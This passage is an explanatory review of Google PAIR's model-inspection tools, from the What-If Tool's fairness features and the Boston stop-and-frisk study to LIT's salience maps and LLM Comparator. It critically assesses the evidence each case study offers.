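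Thresholds can differ a great deal between samples and models. The walkthrough's linear classifier, tested on 5,000 records, reached demographic parity with thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, approving 16% of each group. The men's threshold is close to the one in Wexler and colleagues' sample, but the women's is far lower. The two linear classifiers may not be identical and the approval rates differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size. The difference is still a good reason not to copy a threshold from one setting to another.

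The walkthrough advises users to verify a threshold on a larger test set. One simple way is to split the records in half, let the tool choose thresholds on one half, and set the same thresholds by hand on the other. TensorFlow's *Evaluating Models with the Fairness Indicators Dashboard [Beta]* describes another Google product, a dashboard that compares groups at several thresholds and gives confidence intervals to show how uncertain the results are. Wexler and colleagues list no such intervals among the What-If Tool's measures.

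### The Boston police records

In the fullest account of the fairness features in use, MIT students in a course called Foundations of Information Policy investigated whether the Boston Police Department's stop-and-frisk practices were fair. The department had published more than 150,000 records of encounters from 2011 to 2015. The students trained a linear classifier on a sample of these records to predict whether the officer searched or frisked the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record; the date, time and place; and the officer's name.

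The students loaded the model and some held-out records into the What-If Tool. They edited encounters with scores near 0.5 and looked at partial dependence plots. They had not planned to study individual officers, but when they asked for nearest counterfactuals, they found that, apart from the date and time, many differed from the chosen record only in the officer. In these cases, changing the officer's ID was enough to flip the prediction. The students concluded that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but that the officer mattered most.

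The tool's distance formula makes this result less surprising, because it favours changes of officer as it favours changes of occupation in the census data. A mismatch on a feature with $m$ equally common values adds only

$$m \times \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{m}.$$

If 1,000 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add 0.001 to the distance. If 90% of the people stopped were men, a different gender would add 0.82. If ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, a different officer would add about as much as an age difference of four days. The real numbers for Boston will differ, but changing any feature with hundreds of values adds almost nothing to the distance. The search will therefore rank a record with a different officer as closer than nearly any other, however much or little the officer affects the model's output.

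The students' finding still has some value. If two records differ only in the officer, date and time but the model gives them different predictions, then the officer, or possibly the date or time, must have changed the prediction.

They don't show that the officer matters most. Changing the race might flip just as many predictions, but the search would rarely reveal it because a record with a different race is much farther away. The students also concentrated on scores near 0.5, where a small change to any influential feature can flip the prediction. A fairer comparison would change the officer in each of a random sample of records, then change the race instead, and compare how far the scores move.

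A linear classifier has a fixed weight for each officer and each race, so they could also have found the answer by comparing the weights. That comparison needs some care too, because an officer with three recorded stops, all of them frisks, could get a large weight by chance.

The students then sliced the records by group, compared the confusion matrices at a single threshold and tried the optimisation strategies. They concluded from the equal opportunity analysis that white people had the greatest advantage and Hispanic people a slight one, while Black people were at a slight disadvantage and Asian people at a significant one. Wexler and colleagues don't give the group sizes, error rates or thresholds, so readers can't tell how much of this ranking is due to chance.

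Equal opportunity is also an awkward measure here. Weinberger quotes Hardt's explanation that it concerns people who qualify for a "desirable outcome", such as a loan. In the students' model, the positive outcome is a frisk, and the people who count as qualified are those whom officers frisked. An equal true positive rate would mean that the model correctly predicts the same share of recorded frisks for each race, not that officers had equally good grounds for frisking people of each race.

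### What a copy of past decisions can reveal

Wexler and colleagues argue that analysing a model, instead of the raw records, let the students ask "what if" questions about the department's decisions. A model like this is good for finding patterns in many features at once, and it can lead to questions nobody planned to ask, as it did with the officers. But the students were examining the model's behaviour. If the classifier copies officers' decisions badly, an odd prediction may reflect its own errors, and Wexler and colleagues don't report how accurate it was.

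The records also cover only people the police stopped, so the model can't show how officers chose whom to stop. Suppose that officers stop 100 of 1,000 white residents and 300 of 1,000 Black residents, and frisk half of the people they stop in each group. A model trained on the stops would predict the same 50% chance of a frisk for both groups, even though officers frisked 15% of the Black residents and 5% of the white residents.

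Another limitation is that the model's target records whether a frisk happened, not whether there was good reason for it. Finding out whether officers search some groups on weaker evidence would require data on what the searches found.

The model also doesn't show why the officer's identity predicts a frisk. Some officers may be quicker than others to search people in the same situation. But some may also work in specialist units, on night shifts, or on streets that the location feature describes only roughly. Either explanation would give the officer's identity a large weight. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare officers with similar assignments.

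PAIR's own demonstrations include a classifier of the same type. It mimics COMPAS, a commercial system that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, by predicting which risk category COMPAS would give each person. Users can learn from it which features go with a high COMPAS rating, but they would need records of who actually reoffended to check whether the rating was right.

### How practitioners cope with fairness tools

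The MIT students are one group on one course, and PAIR chose to publish their story. Evidence on how working engineers use these features is thin. Wexler and colleagues report from their usability studies that, in an early version, moving a threshold immediately rearranged the display of datapoints, which users found confusing and slow. The designers replaced that display with confusion matrices and ROC curves, which users liked much better. The change made the tab easier to read, but Wexler and colleagues didn't measure whether it helped people choose better thresholds.

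Some users also needed help with the concepts. The tool's public discussion group, *What-If Tool*, has a thread from October 2023, five years after the launch, titled "Interpreting Fairness in what-if-tool".

Researchers have observed practitioners more closely with other companies' software. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes a study of 12 people who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit, 11 of whom completed the study. Before the interview, each had to explore some data, turn a real-world problem into a prediction task and train a model. They then thought aloud while working in an hour-long session, which included 30 minutes to explore two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

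This design is more realistic than a demonstration on census data, because participants had to decide what to predict before they could measure whether the predictions were fair. The What-If Tool leaves that step to the user, who brings a trained model and a column of correct answers. In the Boston case, the decision to predict frisks instead of justified frisks limited the conclusions more than any threshold did. But the study did not test the What-If Tool. It also gave a dozen newcomers only half an hour to explore, which is better for finding where people get stuck than for judging whether a toolkit would make their finished models fairer.

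## The Language Interpretability Tool, 2020: inspecting text models

The What-If Tool suits data in a table, where every datapoint has the same features. Sentences vary in length, and the fourth word of one film review may have nothing to do with the fourth word of another, so a partial dependence plot has no feature to vary. The tool also expects a model to return a number or a list of class scores, whereas a text model may write a summary, mark the names in a document or link a pronoun to a person.

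PAIR and Google's Language team built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) to inspect text models. Wexler and Tenney announced it on 20 November 2020, in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, as a successor to the What-If Tool that builds on it to cover problems specific to text. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), the paper on its design, argues that no single technique is enough to analyse a text model, and that switching between tools or adapting a method from research code can take days.

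### What a model can expose

LIT lets a model return some of its internals along with its predictions. This goes further than version 1.5 of the What-If Tool, which accepted attribution scores that the user's own code calculated.

BERT, the Google language model in several of PAIR's examples, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. A series of layers then updates each token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens, so "bank" can end up with a different list in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to the mix. A model like BERT can return its embeddings, its attention weights and its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly.

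None of this is compulsory. A model that returns only predictions still works in LIT, but some of the displays won't appear.

### Linked modules

The screen is divided into modules, each with one function. The top half shows a projection of the dataset's embeddings, a table of the datapoints and an editor for the selected datapoint. Tabs in the bottom half show predictions, salience maps, attention weights, performance metrics and a confusion matrix, among other things.

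Selecting data in one module selects it in the others. If a user draws a box around an odd cluster in the projection, the metrics module recalculates the model's accuracy for only those sentences. Clicking a sentence shows its prediction and salience map, and the user can save the group as a named slice. The Embedding Projector could show the cluster but not the model's accuracy on it.

Users can also compare two models, or one model's output on two sentences, side by side. With two models loaded, users can select a cell of the confusion matrix to find datapoints on which the models disagree.

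Besides letting users edit sentences by hand, LIT can swap one word for another throughout the dataset, paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, or retrieve similar sentences. It also includes HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to look for a small change that flips the prediction. LIT puts the new sentences in a holding area where the user can correct their labels, because an edit often changes the right answer. The tool records which original each new sentence came from.

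### How the tool recognises what a model offers

PAIR couldn't write a separate version of LIT for every kind of text model, so engineers describe their own model and data in a "spec", a list of named fields with a type for each. In textual entailment, for example, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset's spec lists "premise" and "hypothesis" as text, and "label" as a category with three possible values. The model's input spec lists the two text fields. Its output spec might list a field of embeddings and a field of class probabilities, with a note that the correct answers are in "label".

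Each module checks the specs for types it can use. The metrics module finds the class probabilities, uses the note to locate the right answers, and calculates accuracy. The projection appears only if a field has the embedding type. Users can also slice the results by dataset fields that the model doesn't use, such as "genre".

The modules depend on the types, not on the model's code, so LIT works with models from TensorFlow, PyTorch or a remote server, and a researcher can add a new type with a new module to display it. However, LIT can't access a model's internals by itself. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that methods that have to manipulate parts of the model take more code than in tools tied to one software library.

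### Salience from gradients

A salience map colours each token by its estimated influence on the prediction. Suppose a classifier scores the review "not a good film", with higher scores for more positive reviews, and each word's embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds.

The program computes how the score $f$ changes with each number in each word's embedding, with the model's parameters held fixed. For word $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the result is the gradient $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f$. If the gradient for "not" is (−0.6, −0.8), raising the first number in its embedding by 0.01 would lower the score by about 0.006.

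The map needs one number for each word. Two of the simplest ways to compute it are the length of the gradient, $\|g_i\|_2$, known as Grad L2, and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $g_i \cdot x_i$, known as gradient times input.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Grad L2 | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0.5, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| a | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
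| good | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| film | (2, −1.5) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 |

Grad L2 gives "film" the same importance as "good", but gradient times input gives it none, because the embedding of "film" is at right angles to its gradient. Grad L2 measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a word's embedding, but not whether the word raises or lowers the score. Gradient times input estimates how much the word adds to or takes from the score, and would be exact if the model were linear.

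Both formulas fail when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with a number $x$ until $x$ is 1 and then stays at 1. When $x$ is 3, the gradient is zero, so both formulas give zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would wipe out the whole score. Integrated gradients, the method mentioned earlier for the What-If Tool, corrects this by moving the input in $m$ small steps from a neutral baseline $b$ to its real value and averaging the gradients along the way:

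$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full contribution. For text, the user has to choose the baseline, which may be a list of zeros or the embedding of a "mask" token that stands for a missing word.

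### Salience from LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the sentence with random words masked out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weight for each word is that word's salience.

Suppose the program masks only "not" and "good", and the model gives these probabilities that the review is positive.

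| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 |
| "good" only | 0.9 |
| "not" only | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 |

If all four copies count equally, the weight for "not" is the average with it minus the average without it, which is 0.25 − 0.70, or −0.45. The weight for "good" is 0.55 − 0.40, or +0.15, so the map would colour "good" as a positive influence. That positive weight comes from the copies without "not". In the actual sentence, "good" lowers the score, since masking it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3.

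LIME reduces this problem by giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If it ignored the copy with neither word, the weight for "good" would be −0.1. The sign of a word's weight can therefore depend on a setting that the person reading the map never sees. A linear formula also can't express one word reversing the effect of another. LIME is slow because it needs a prediction for each masked copy. A 20-word sentence has over a million possible sets of masked words, so LIME uses a sample of perhaps a thousand.

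### Fifty-six sentences with "not"

Tenney and colleagues present three case studies. They chose the models and wrote up the results themselves, so the cases show what an expert can do with LIT but not how often it reveals faults.

In the first, they asked how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They loaded sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews, searched for the word "not" and found 56 matches. The model was right on all of them. This is a good result but doesn't prove the model is reliable, since a model that got 5% of such sentences wrong would still get all 56 right about one time in 18. A crude rule that treats "not" as a sign of a bad review might also score well, depending on how many of the 56 were negative, which Tenney and colleagues don't report.

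They then examined one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." In the salience maps, "not" and "ultimate" appeared to matter most. Deleting "not" produced a strongly positive prediction. Putting "not" back and changing "ultimate" to "worst" produced a mildly positive one.

The classifier isn't following the crude rule for this sentence, since it labelled the last version positive even though that version contains "not". Nor is it simply adding up a score for each word, unless it scores "worst" as more favourable than "ultimate". So it does combine "not" with the words around it, at least here.

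The evidence comes from the edits, which an engineer could make without looking inside the model. The salience map only highlighted two words in a seven-word sentence, and most readers would have picked the same two. Tenney and colleagues could have learned much more by using LIT's generators to delete "not" from all 56 sentences, correcting the labels, and counting how often the model was still right.

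### Pronouns and occupations

The second case concerns coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. Tenney and colleagues loaded a coreference model and Winogender, a set of test sentences for detecting gender bias. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the set. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. In a paired sentence, the pronoun refers to someone who was "already dead", so it must be the passenger. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they", and the right answer is the same in all of them. Crowd workers gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

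Tenney and colleagues used LIT's plot of numerical features to select the occupations in which, according to US labour statistics, fewer than 25% of workers are women. They then split the results by pronoun and by right answer. When the right answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns only 37.5% of the time.

Tenney and colleagues don't give the counts behind these percentages, but the smallest number of sentences per pronoun that fits both is 24, with 20 right for "he" and 9 right for "she". Rudinger and colleagues wrote 720 sentences for 60 occupations. For each occupation and pronoun, the occupation is the right answer in only two sentences, one that mentions a specific second person, such as "the passenger", and one that says "someone". If Tenney and colleagues used the whole dataset, 24 sentences per pronoun would cover 12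 occupations.

The matched sentences differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must have changed the model's answers on them. The size of the gap on other sentences is less certain, because 12 occupations is a small sample and the two sentences for each are nearly identical.

The figures also don't show that the model has learned stereotypes about particular occupations. It might instead be more likely to link male pronouns than female pronouns to any occupation. The three older systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested all did this to some extent. The most accurate type, a neural network, linked 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female pronouns to the occupation. To distinguish the two explanations, Tenney and colleagues would need to report the same percentages for occupations in which most workers are women. The 83% doesn't necessarily reflect skill either, since a model that linked every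 "he" to the occupation would score 100% on this slice and 0% on the sentences where the other person is the right answer.

PAIR later published a walk-through of the same case on the website of the tool, now called the Learning Interpretability Tool. The walk-through, *Gender Bias in Coreference*, reports an accuracy of 91% for male pronouns, 37% for female pronouns, and about 63% over the whole dataset. It doesn't explain why the figure for male pronouns changed from 83%, but the change may come from a different trained copy of the model. Accuracy for female pronouns is nearly the same in both accounts.

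This is the best supported of the three cases, but much of the credit belongs to the dataset, which Rudinger and colleagues had already used to find gender bias in other systems two years before LIT existed. LIT made the comparison quick and let the user go straight from a percentage to the sentences behind it. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the dataset can show that a system is biased but can't prove that it isn't.

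### A summary and its neighbours in the training data

In the third case, Tenney and colleagues looked for the source of a mistake in generated text. Google's text-generating model T5 had summarized news articles. LIT scored each summary with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases it shares with one written by a person, and plotted the scores. The team picked a summary with a middling score and found that it wrongly said a "former captain" had replaced the cricketer Alastair Cook as captain.

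T5 writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. LIT showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. To find out why, Tenney and colleagues compared embeddings from the part of T5 that generates the output and retrieved the 25 nearest neighbours from the training data. "Captain" occurred 34 times in these examples, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this as evidence that the training data had strongly biased the model towards the wrong phrase.

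The explanation is plausible, but the counts don't test it. Examples close to a passage about a cricket captain will mostly be about captains, whether or not they caused the mistake. The search also used the model's own representation of the text it was writing, which makes neighbours with similar wording even more likely. At a minimum, the counts need a comparison with, say, 25 randomly chosen cricket reports from the same data. Testing whether the 25 examples caused the mistake would require removing them, retraining the model and checking whether it still makes the mistake. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and T5 might make the mistake anyway because of thousands of other examples.

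### Can salience maps find a planted shortcut?

The sentiment case used salience maps on a sentence where the answer was easy to guess. The maps would be more valuable if they could reveal a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. Some BERT classifiers trained on film reviews rely mostly on a rating such as "3 out of 10" when the review contains one.

Different methods can point to different words, however. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used LIT to display four maps of one film-review sentence for the same BERT model. The token "eastwood" had the highest score of any token under Grad L2, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer couldn't tell from these maps whether the model associated certain names with good reviews.

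Nobody knows which words a real model relies on, so there is normally no way to check whether a salience map is right. Bastings, who had also worked on LIT, and her colleagues got round this by planting shortcuts in the data. They took three English datasets (short film-review sentences, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and added 20% more examples containing made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token marked a positive example and another a negative one. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

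They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sentences where only the planted tokens predicted the label, models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. On ordinary test data, the shortcuts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an engineer who checked only that accuracy would have seen almost no sign of them.

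The test then asks how many of the planted tokens each method ranks at the top. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens and a test set $D$, the precision is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\text{number of planted tokens among the top } k \text{ in } x}{k}.$$

If a shortcut has two tokens and a map puts one of them in its top two, that sentence scores 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence. The results for integrated gradients and LIME come from one of the better settings that Bastings and colleagues tried.

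| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad L2 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

No method was reliable for every model and shortcut. Grad L2 was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of a two-token shortcut in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. An engineer who tested a method on one model and then trusted it on another could have missed a shortcut that determined the prediction.

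Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging a gradient's values instead of taking its length cut the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing a baseline of zeros with the mask token raised precision on the long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99 for a single token. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

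In an example from Wexler and Tenney's announcement, a salience map of a wrong prediction seemed to show that the word "laughable" had raised a review's positive score. Grad L2 can't show whether a word raised or lowered a score because its values have no sign, and the gradient methods that do have a sign were much less accurate for BERT in these results. The better check is to delete "laughable" and see whether the score falls.

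Bastings and colleagues' test is the strongest evidence on the methods in LIT because the correct answers were known and the researchers verified them. But the planted tokens were perfect predictors that appeared nowhere in the original data, while real shortcuts are usually ordinary words that predict the label correctly only some of the time. The results come from a single run of each model, and the methods may perform differently on larger models or on tasks other than binary classification of English text. The test also measures whether a shortcut is at the top of the map, not whether a person who didn't know about it would recognise it there.

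In an earlier test on image models, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general this is, reporting that the result depends on the data and that Guided BackProp passes a modified version of the check. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text* lists the same four methods for its demonstration classifier that Bastings and colleagues tested, and neither Guided BackProp nor Guided GradCAM is among them.

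Even an accurate map shows only which words matter, not what the model does with them. Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with two sentiment classifiers whose gradient maps highlighted the same words in a sentence, although the classifiers gave different predictions and one was wrong.

### How much text the tool can hold

Tenney and colleagues say LIT can handle about 10,000 examples at once, a tenth of the What-If Tool's limit for simple tables. They note that it doesn't scale as well as programs that calculate metrics without an interactive display, and that it isn't suited to monitoring a model during training. LIT's server stores each prediction, so users can move between modules without rerunning a large model like BERT.

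The limit applies to the examples in the browser. In the summarization case, Tenney and colleagues had already built an index of the training data. The server searched that index, and LIT loaded only the 25 neighbours the search found.

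## PAIR's tools for large language models, 2022 to 2026

A large language model (LLM) writes text in response to a prompt, the instructions and material a user gives it. The same model can draft an email, explain a law or write a program. PAIR's earlier tools were mostly for models that choose among a few answers. A confusion matrix needs one correct answer for each datapoint, and the search for a counterfactual needs predictions that are clearly the same or different. But a request for a birthday poem has no single correct answer, and an LLM may write a different poem each time.

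Free text is also slow to inspect. An engineer can scan 500 predicted labels in a few minutes, but reading 500 answers at a minute each takes a full working day.

Many users also can't access the model's weights, because the company that owns the model runs it on its own servers. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, note that most practitioners see only the text that goes in and comes out. These practitioners usually didn't train the model either, so when an answer is bad, they can fix only the prompt.

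### The Language Interpretability Tool under a new name

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) expanded beyond language before LLMs became popular, when version 0.4 added support for tables and images in November 2021. PAIR announced version 0.5 as the Learning Interpretability Tool on 6 December 2022, according to the tool's mailing list, *lit-annoucements*. The project's page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, confirms the change of name.

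Version 0.5 of LIT took over many functions of PAIR's older tools. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, list a "Dive" display for exploring data, new attribution methods for tables, and a capacity of 100,000 datapoints, ten times LIT's stated limit in 2020. Version 1.0 followed in September 2023, with built-in metrics for question answering.

Later versions of LIT concentrated on prompts. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 1.1.1 extended the Sequence Salience module to GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose weights anyone can download. Version 1.3 made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service and added prompt debugging for Gemini, Google's main commercial model. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so outside developers can edit prompts and compare responses but presumably can't compute gradients for it.

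### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Sequence Salience extends salience maps from a single predicted label to a passage of generated text. The probability of each token that an LLM writes depends on everything before it. The user selects part of the response, and the program runs the prompt and response through the model again to calculate a loss for the selected tokens $T$:

$$L = -\sum_{t\in T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{all tokens before } y_t).$$

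The loss is low when the model gives the selected tokens high probabilities. The Grad L2 score of an earlier token $i$, with embedding $x_i$, is then

$$s_i = \|\nabla_{x_i} L\|_2.$$

A token scores highly if a tiny change to its embedding would make the selected text much more or less likely. The module also offers gradient times input. Both methods score every earlier token at once, so they are much faster than LIME.

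A developer can also type in the answer they wanted, instead of selecting text the model wrote, and see which parts of the prompt would most affect that answer's probability.

Scores for a thousand tokens are hard to read, so the program can add them up by word, sentence, line or paragraph. This favours long segments. A 30-token sentence with an average score of 0.1 gets a total of 3, while a four-token instruction with 0.5 for each token gets 2. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say that, in their informal experience, it isn't a major problem, because short segments such as punctuation don't get high scores and the important ones are easy to spot. But the bias would itself produce low totals for short segments. A user who suspects it can switch to the single-token display.

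### Why the model recommended a quiche

Tenney and colleagues illustrate the method with a developer building a restaurant feature on Gemma. The prompt contains three worked examples (few-shot prompting), each with a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation.

The developer tests the prompt on a diner who likes cheese, can't eat eggs, and is considering a Quiche Lorraine. The model correctly describes the dish as a savoury tart with cheese and eggs, then writes that the diner might not like it "but it's worth trying".

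To find out why, the developer selects the recommendation and looks at the sentence-level salience map. One of the darkest lines is the analysis in the second example, which is about onion soup for somebody who dislikes onions. According to the analysis, the soup contains onions, "which you don't like", but the recommendation on the next line is "You have to try it." This was probably copied by mistake from the first example, which recommends a macaron in the same words. The developer corrects the recommendation and reruns the test.

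The map highlighted the line above the faulty one, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. In a prompt with three short examples, careful proofreading would have found the same mistake, but a map could save a lot of reading in a prompt of several pages.

The explanation also needs testing, because Tenney and colleagues say that the developer reran the prompt but don't report what the model wrote. All three examples recommend the dish, so the prompt contains no example of a refusal. Correcting the second example, the onion soup, would both remove a contradiction and add a refusal, and either change could affect the answer. A developer could separate the two effects by deleting that example instead, which would remove the contradiction without adding a refusal. The developer should also try several other dishes, since a prompt that works for quiche may fail for an omelette.

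Next, the developer adds two principles to the prompt, one asking for brief analysis and the other for clear advice about dietary restrictions. The model now answers "Not suitable for you". The map gives equally high scores to the second principle and the model's own analysis. The new answer is better evidence than the map that the additions worked, although the example doesn't show which principle was necessary.

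A third example shows that improving the salience map doesn't always correct the model's answer. The model set up an arithmetic problem with the right numbers but miscalculated, and the salience was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. When the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the salience became concentrated on the relevant numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the model still got the answer wrong.

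Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and describing the maps as useful heuristics. They prefer Grad L2 partly because of planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, but those tests used classifiers, and Tenney and colleagues report no similar test on an LLM's free text. They also wrote the three examples themselves, as illustrations. A map is therefore best used to choose which line to edit first, and editing that line then shows whether it mattered.

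### Using one LLM to judge two others

Sequence Salience helps with one response at a time. LLM developers also need to know whether a newly trained version of a model is better than the old one across hundreds or thousands of prompts. Paying people to compare the answers is expensive for dozens of versions, so many developers ask another LLM to judge them.

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google uses an LLM judge to compare two models. Both models answer each prompt. The judge reads the two answers, writes an explanation and rates them on a seven-point scale. The software converts each rating to a score from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). Because the order of the answers can affect the rating, the software collects several ratings for each prompt, half with the order reversed, and averages the scores. Model A wins if the average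 is above 0.25, model B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything between is a tie.

Suppose the judge scores A's answer 1, 1 and 0.5 when it comes first, and −0.5, −0.5 and −1 when it comes second. The average is 0.08, a tie. If A's answer had always come first, the average would have been 0.83, a clear win. Reversing the order doesn't remove other biases, such as a bias toward long answers, which affects the scores in either position.

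The result is a summary such as "A wins 54% of the time", which has the same weakness as an overall accuracy. More than 20 engineers and researchers at Google told Kahng and colleagues that they wanted to know the reasons for such numbers. They were reading the answers in spreadsheets, which are poorly suited to long text, and writing their own code to calculate scores for each type of prompt.

### When, why and how one model wins

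PAIR built LLM Comparator for these users. It shows the prompts and both answers in a table, with charts beside it. Clicking on a chart filters the table, so the user can see the answers that a number summarizes, as in LIT.

One chart splits the results into categories, such as coding or email writing, to show when a model wins. Each category has a 95% confidence interval, which the What-If Tool's fairness display lacked. If we ignore ties, a win rate of 54% on 371 prompts, the number in Kahng and colleagues' demonstration, has an interval of about 49% to 59%, so it could easily be chance. At the same win rate, a category of 40 prompts would have an interval of 39% to 69%. With ten categories, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant difference even if the models are equally good on all of them.

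A second display shows why the judge preferred one model. An LLM condenses the judge's explanations into short statements and proposes labels such as "is more concise". The program then matches statements to labels using embeddings and counts how often the judge gave each reason for preferring model A or model B.

Kahng and colleagues tested the matching on ten pairs of models. To decide which labels fitted each statement, they used a separate language model that had agreed with human judgement on 91% of 800 cases. They measured accuracy by Jaccard similarity, the number of matches that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. LLM Comparator scored 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. But its ten labels covered only 43% of the judge's statements, about the same share as the other methods, so this display leaves out the rest.

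The display also shows the judge's written reasons, which may not be what determined its rating. An LLM's reasons may differ from those of the people who will use the model.

The third part shows how the answers differ. It lists phrases that are much more common in one model's answers, and users can write short functions to count things like words or bulleted lists. PAIR's project page, *LLM Comparator*, gives an example comparing two versions of Gemma. The judge preferred version 1.1, mostly because of the amount of detail. Version 1.1 also used more bulleted lists and never began an answer with "Sure", which version 1.0 often did. These counts don't depend on the judge, so they are the most reliable part of the comparison, but they don't show whether people would prefer the lists.

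### What Google's engineers did with it

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use LLM Comparator in sessions of about 45 minutes. All six had run a side-by-side evaluation of models in the previous month, and each explored a recent evaluation of their own while thinking aloud. The sessions were more realistic than a prepared demonstration because the participants had a reason to care about the results.

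Two of them began by reading individual answers. One checked the judge by hiding its scores and trying to predict them. The other noticed that their own model had answered a coding question with only code, while the older model had added an explanation. This person filtered for coding prompts, found more cases, and saw that the judge often praised the older model for clear explanations. They suspected that a particular change to their model had caused the difference.

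Three other participants searched for phrases that signal faults they already knew about, such as "I'm sorry", which often marks a refusal to answer. The sixth participant found the clearest new failure after noticing a category with an unusually high win rate, where many of the judge's reasons concerned conciseness. The participant then wrote a function to count words and found irrelevant answers of only one or two words. Sorting every answer by length would also have found them, but the participant had no reason to check length before seeing the chart.

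A survey covered 26 people who had used the tool repeatedly. Eighteen often read individual answers, and 15 often formed hypotheses about a model's behaviour. Twenty of the 24 who answered the question found the tool helpful for telling two models apart with confidence. Only 12 of the 26 were satisfied with the features for finding patterns. People who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, so a survey of repeat users will overstate satisfaction. The tool's designers ran both studies, and neither study compared the tool with the spreadsheets it replaced.

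The usage figures are stronger evidence that engineers wanted such a tool. The first paper on the project, by Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), also titled *LLM Comparator*, reported over 400 users and 1,000 evaluations in three months, and after five months there were more than 1,000 users and 2,500 evaluations. But Google's evaluation software gave people a direct link to LLM Comparator whenever an evaluation finished, so some may have clicked just once out of curiosity. A little over a quarter of users had analysed at least three evaluations, and about a tenth had analysed ten or more. PAIR's accounts of the design of the What-If Tool and LIT include no such figures, so LLM Comparator has the best record of regular use among the three.

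### PAIR's move into Google DeepMind

PAIR's founders had stepped back by the time it built these tools. Wattenberg was due to join Harvard in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, according to Harvard SEAS. Harvard's profile *Martin Wattenberg*, however, describes him as a part-time member of PAIR, and Harvard's Kempner Institute lists Viégas as a principal scientist at Google.

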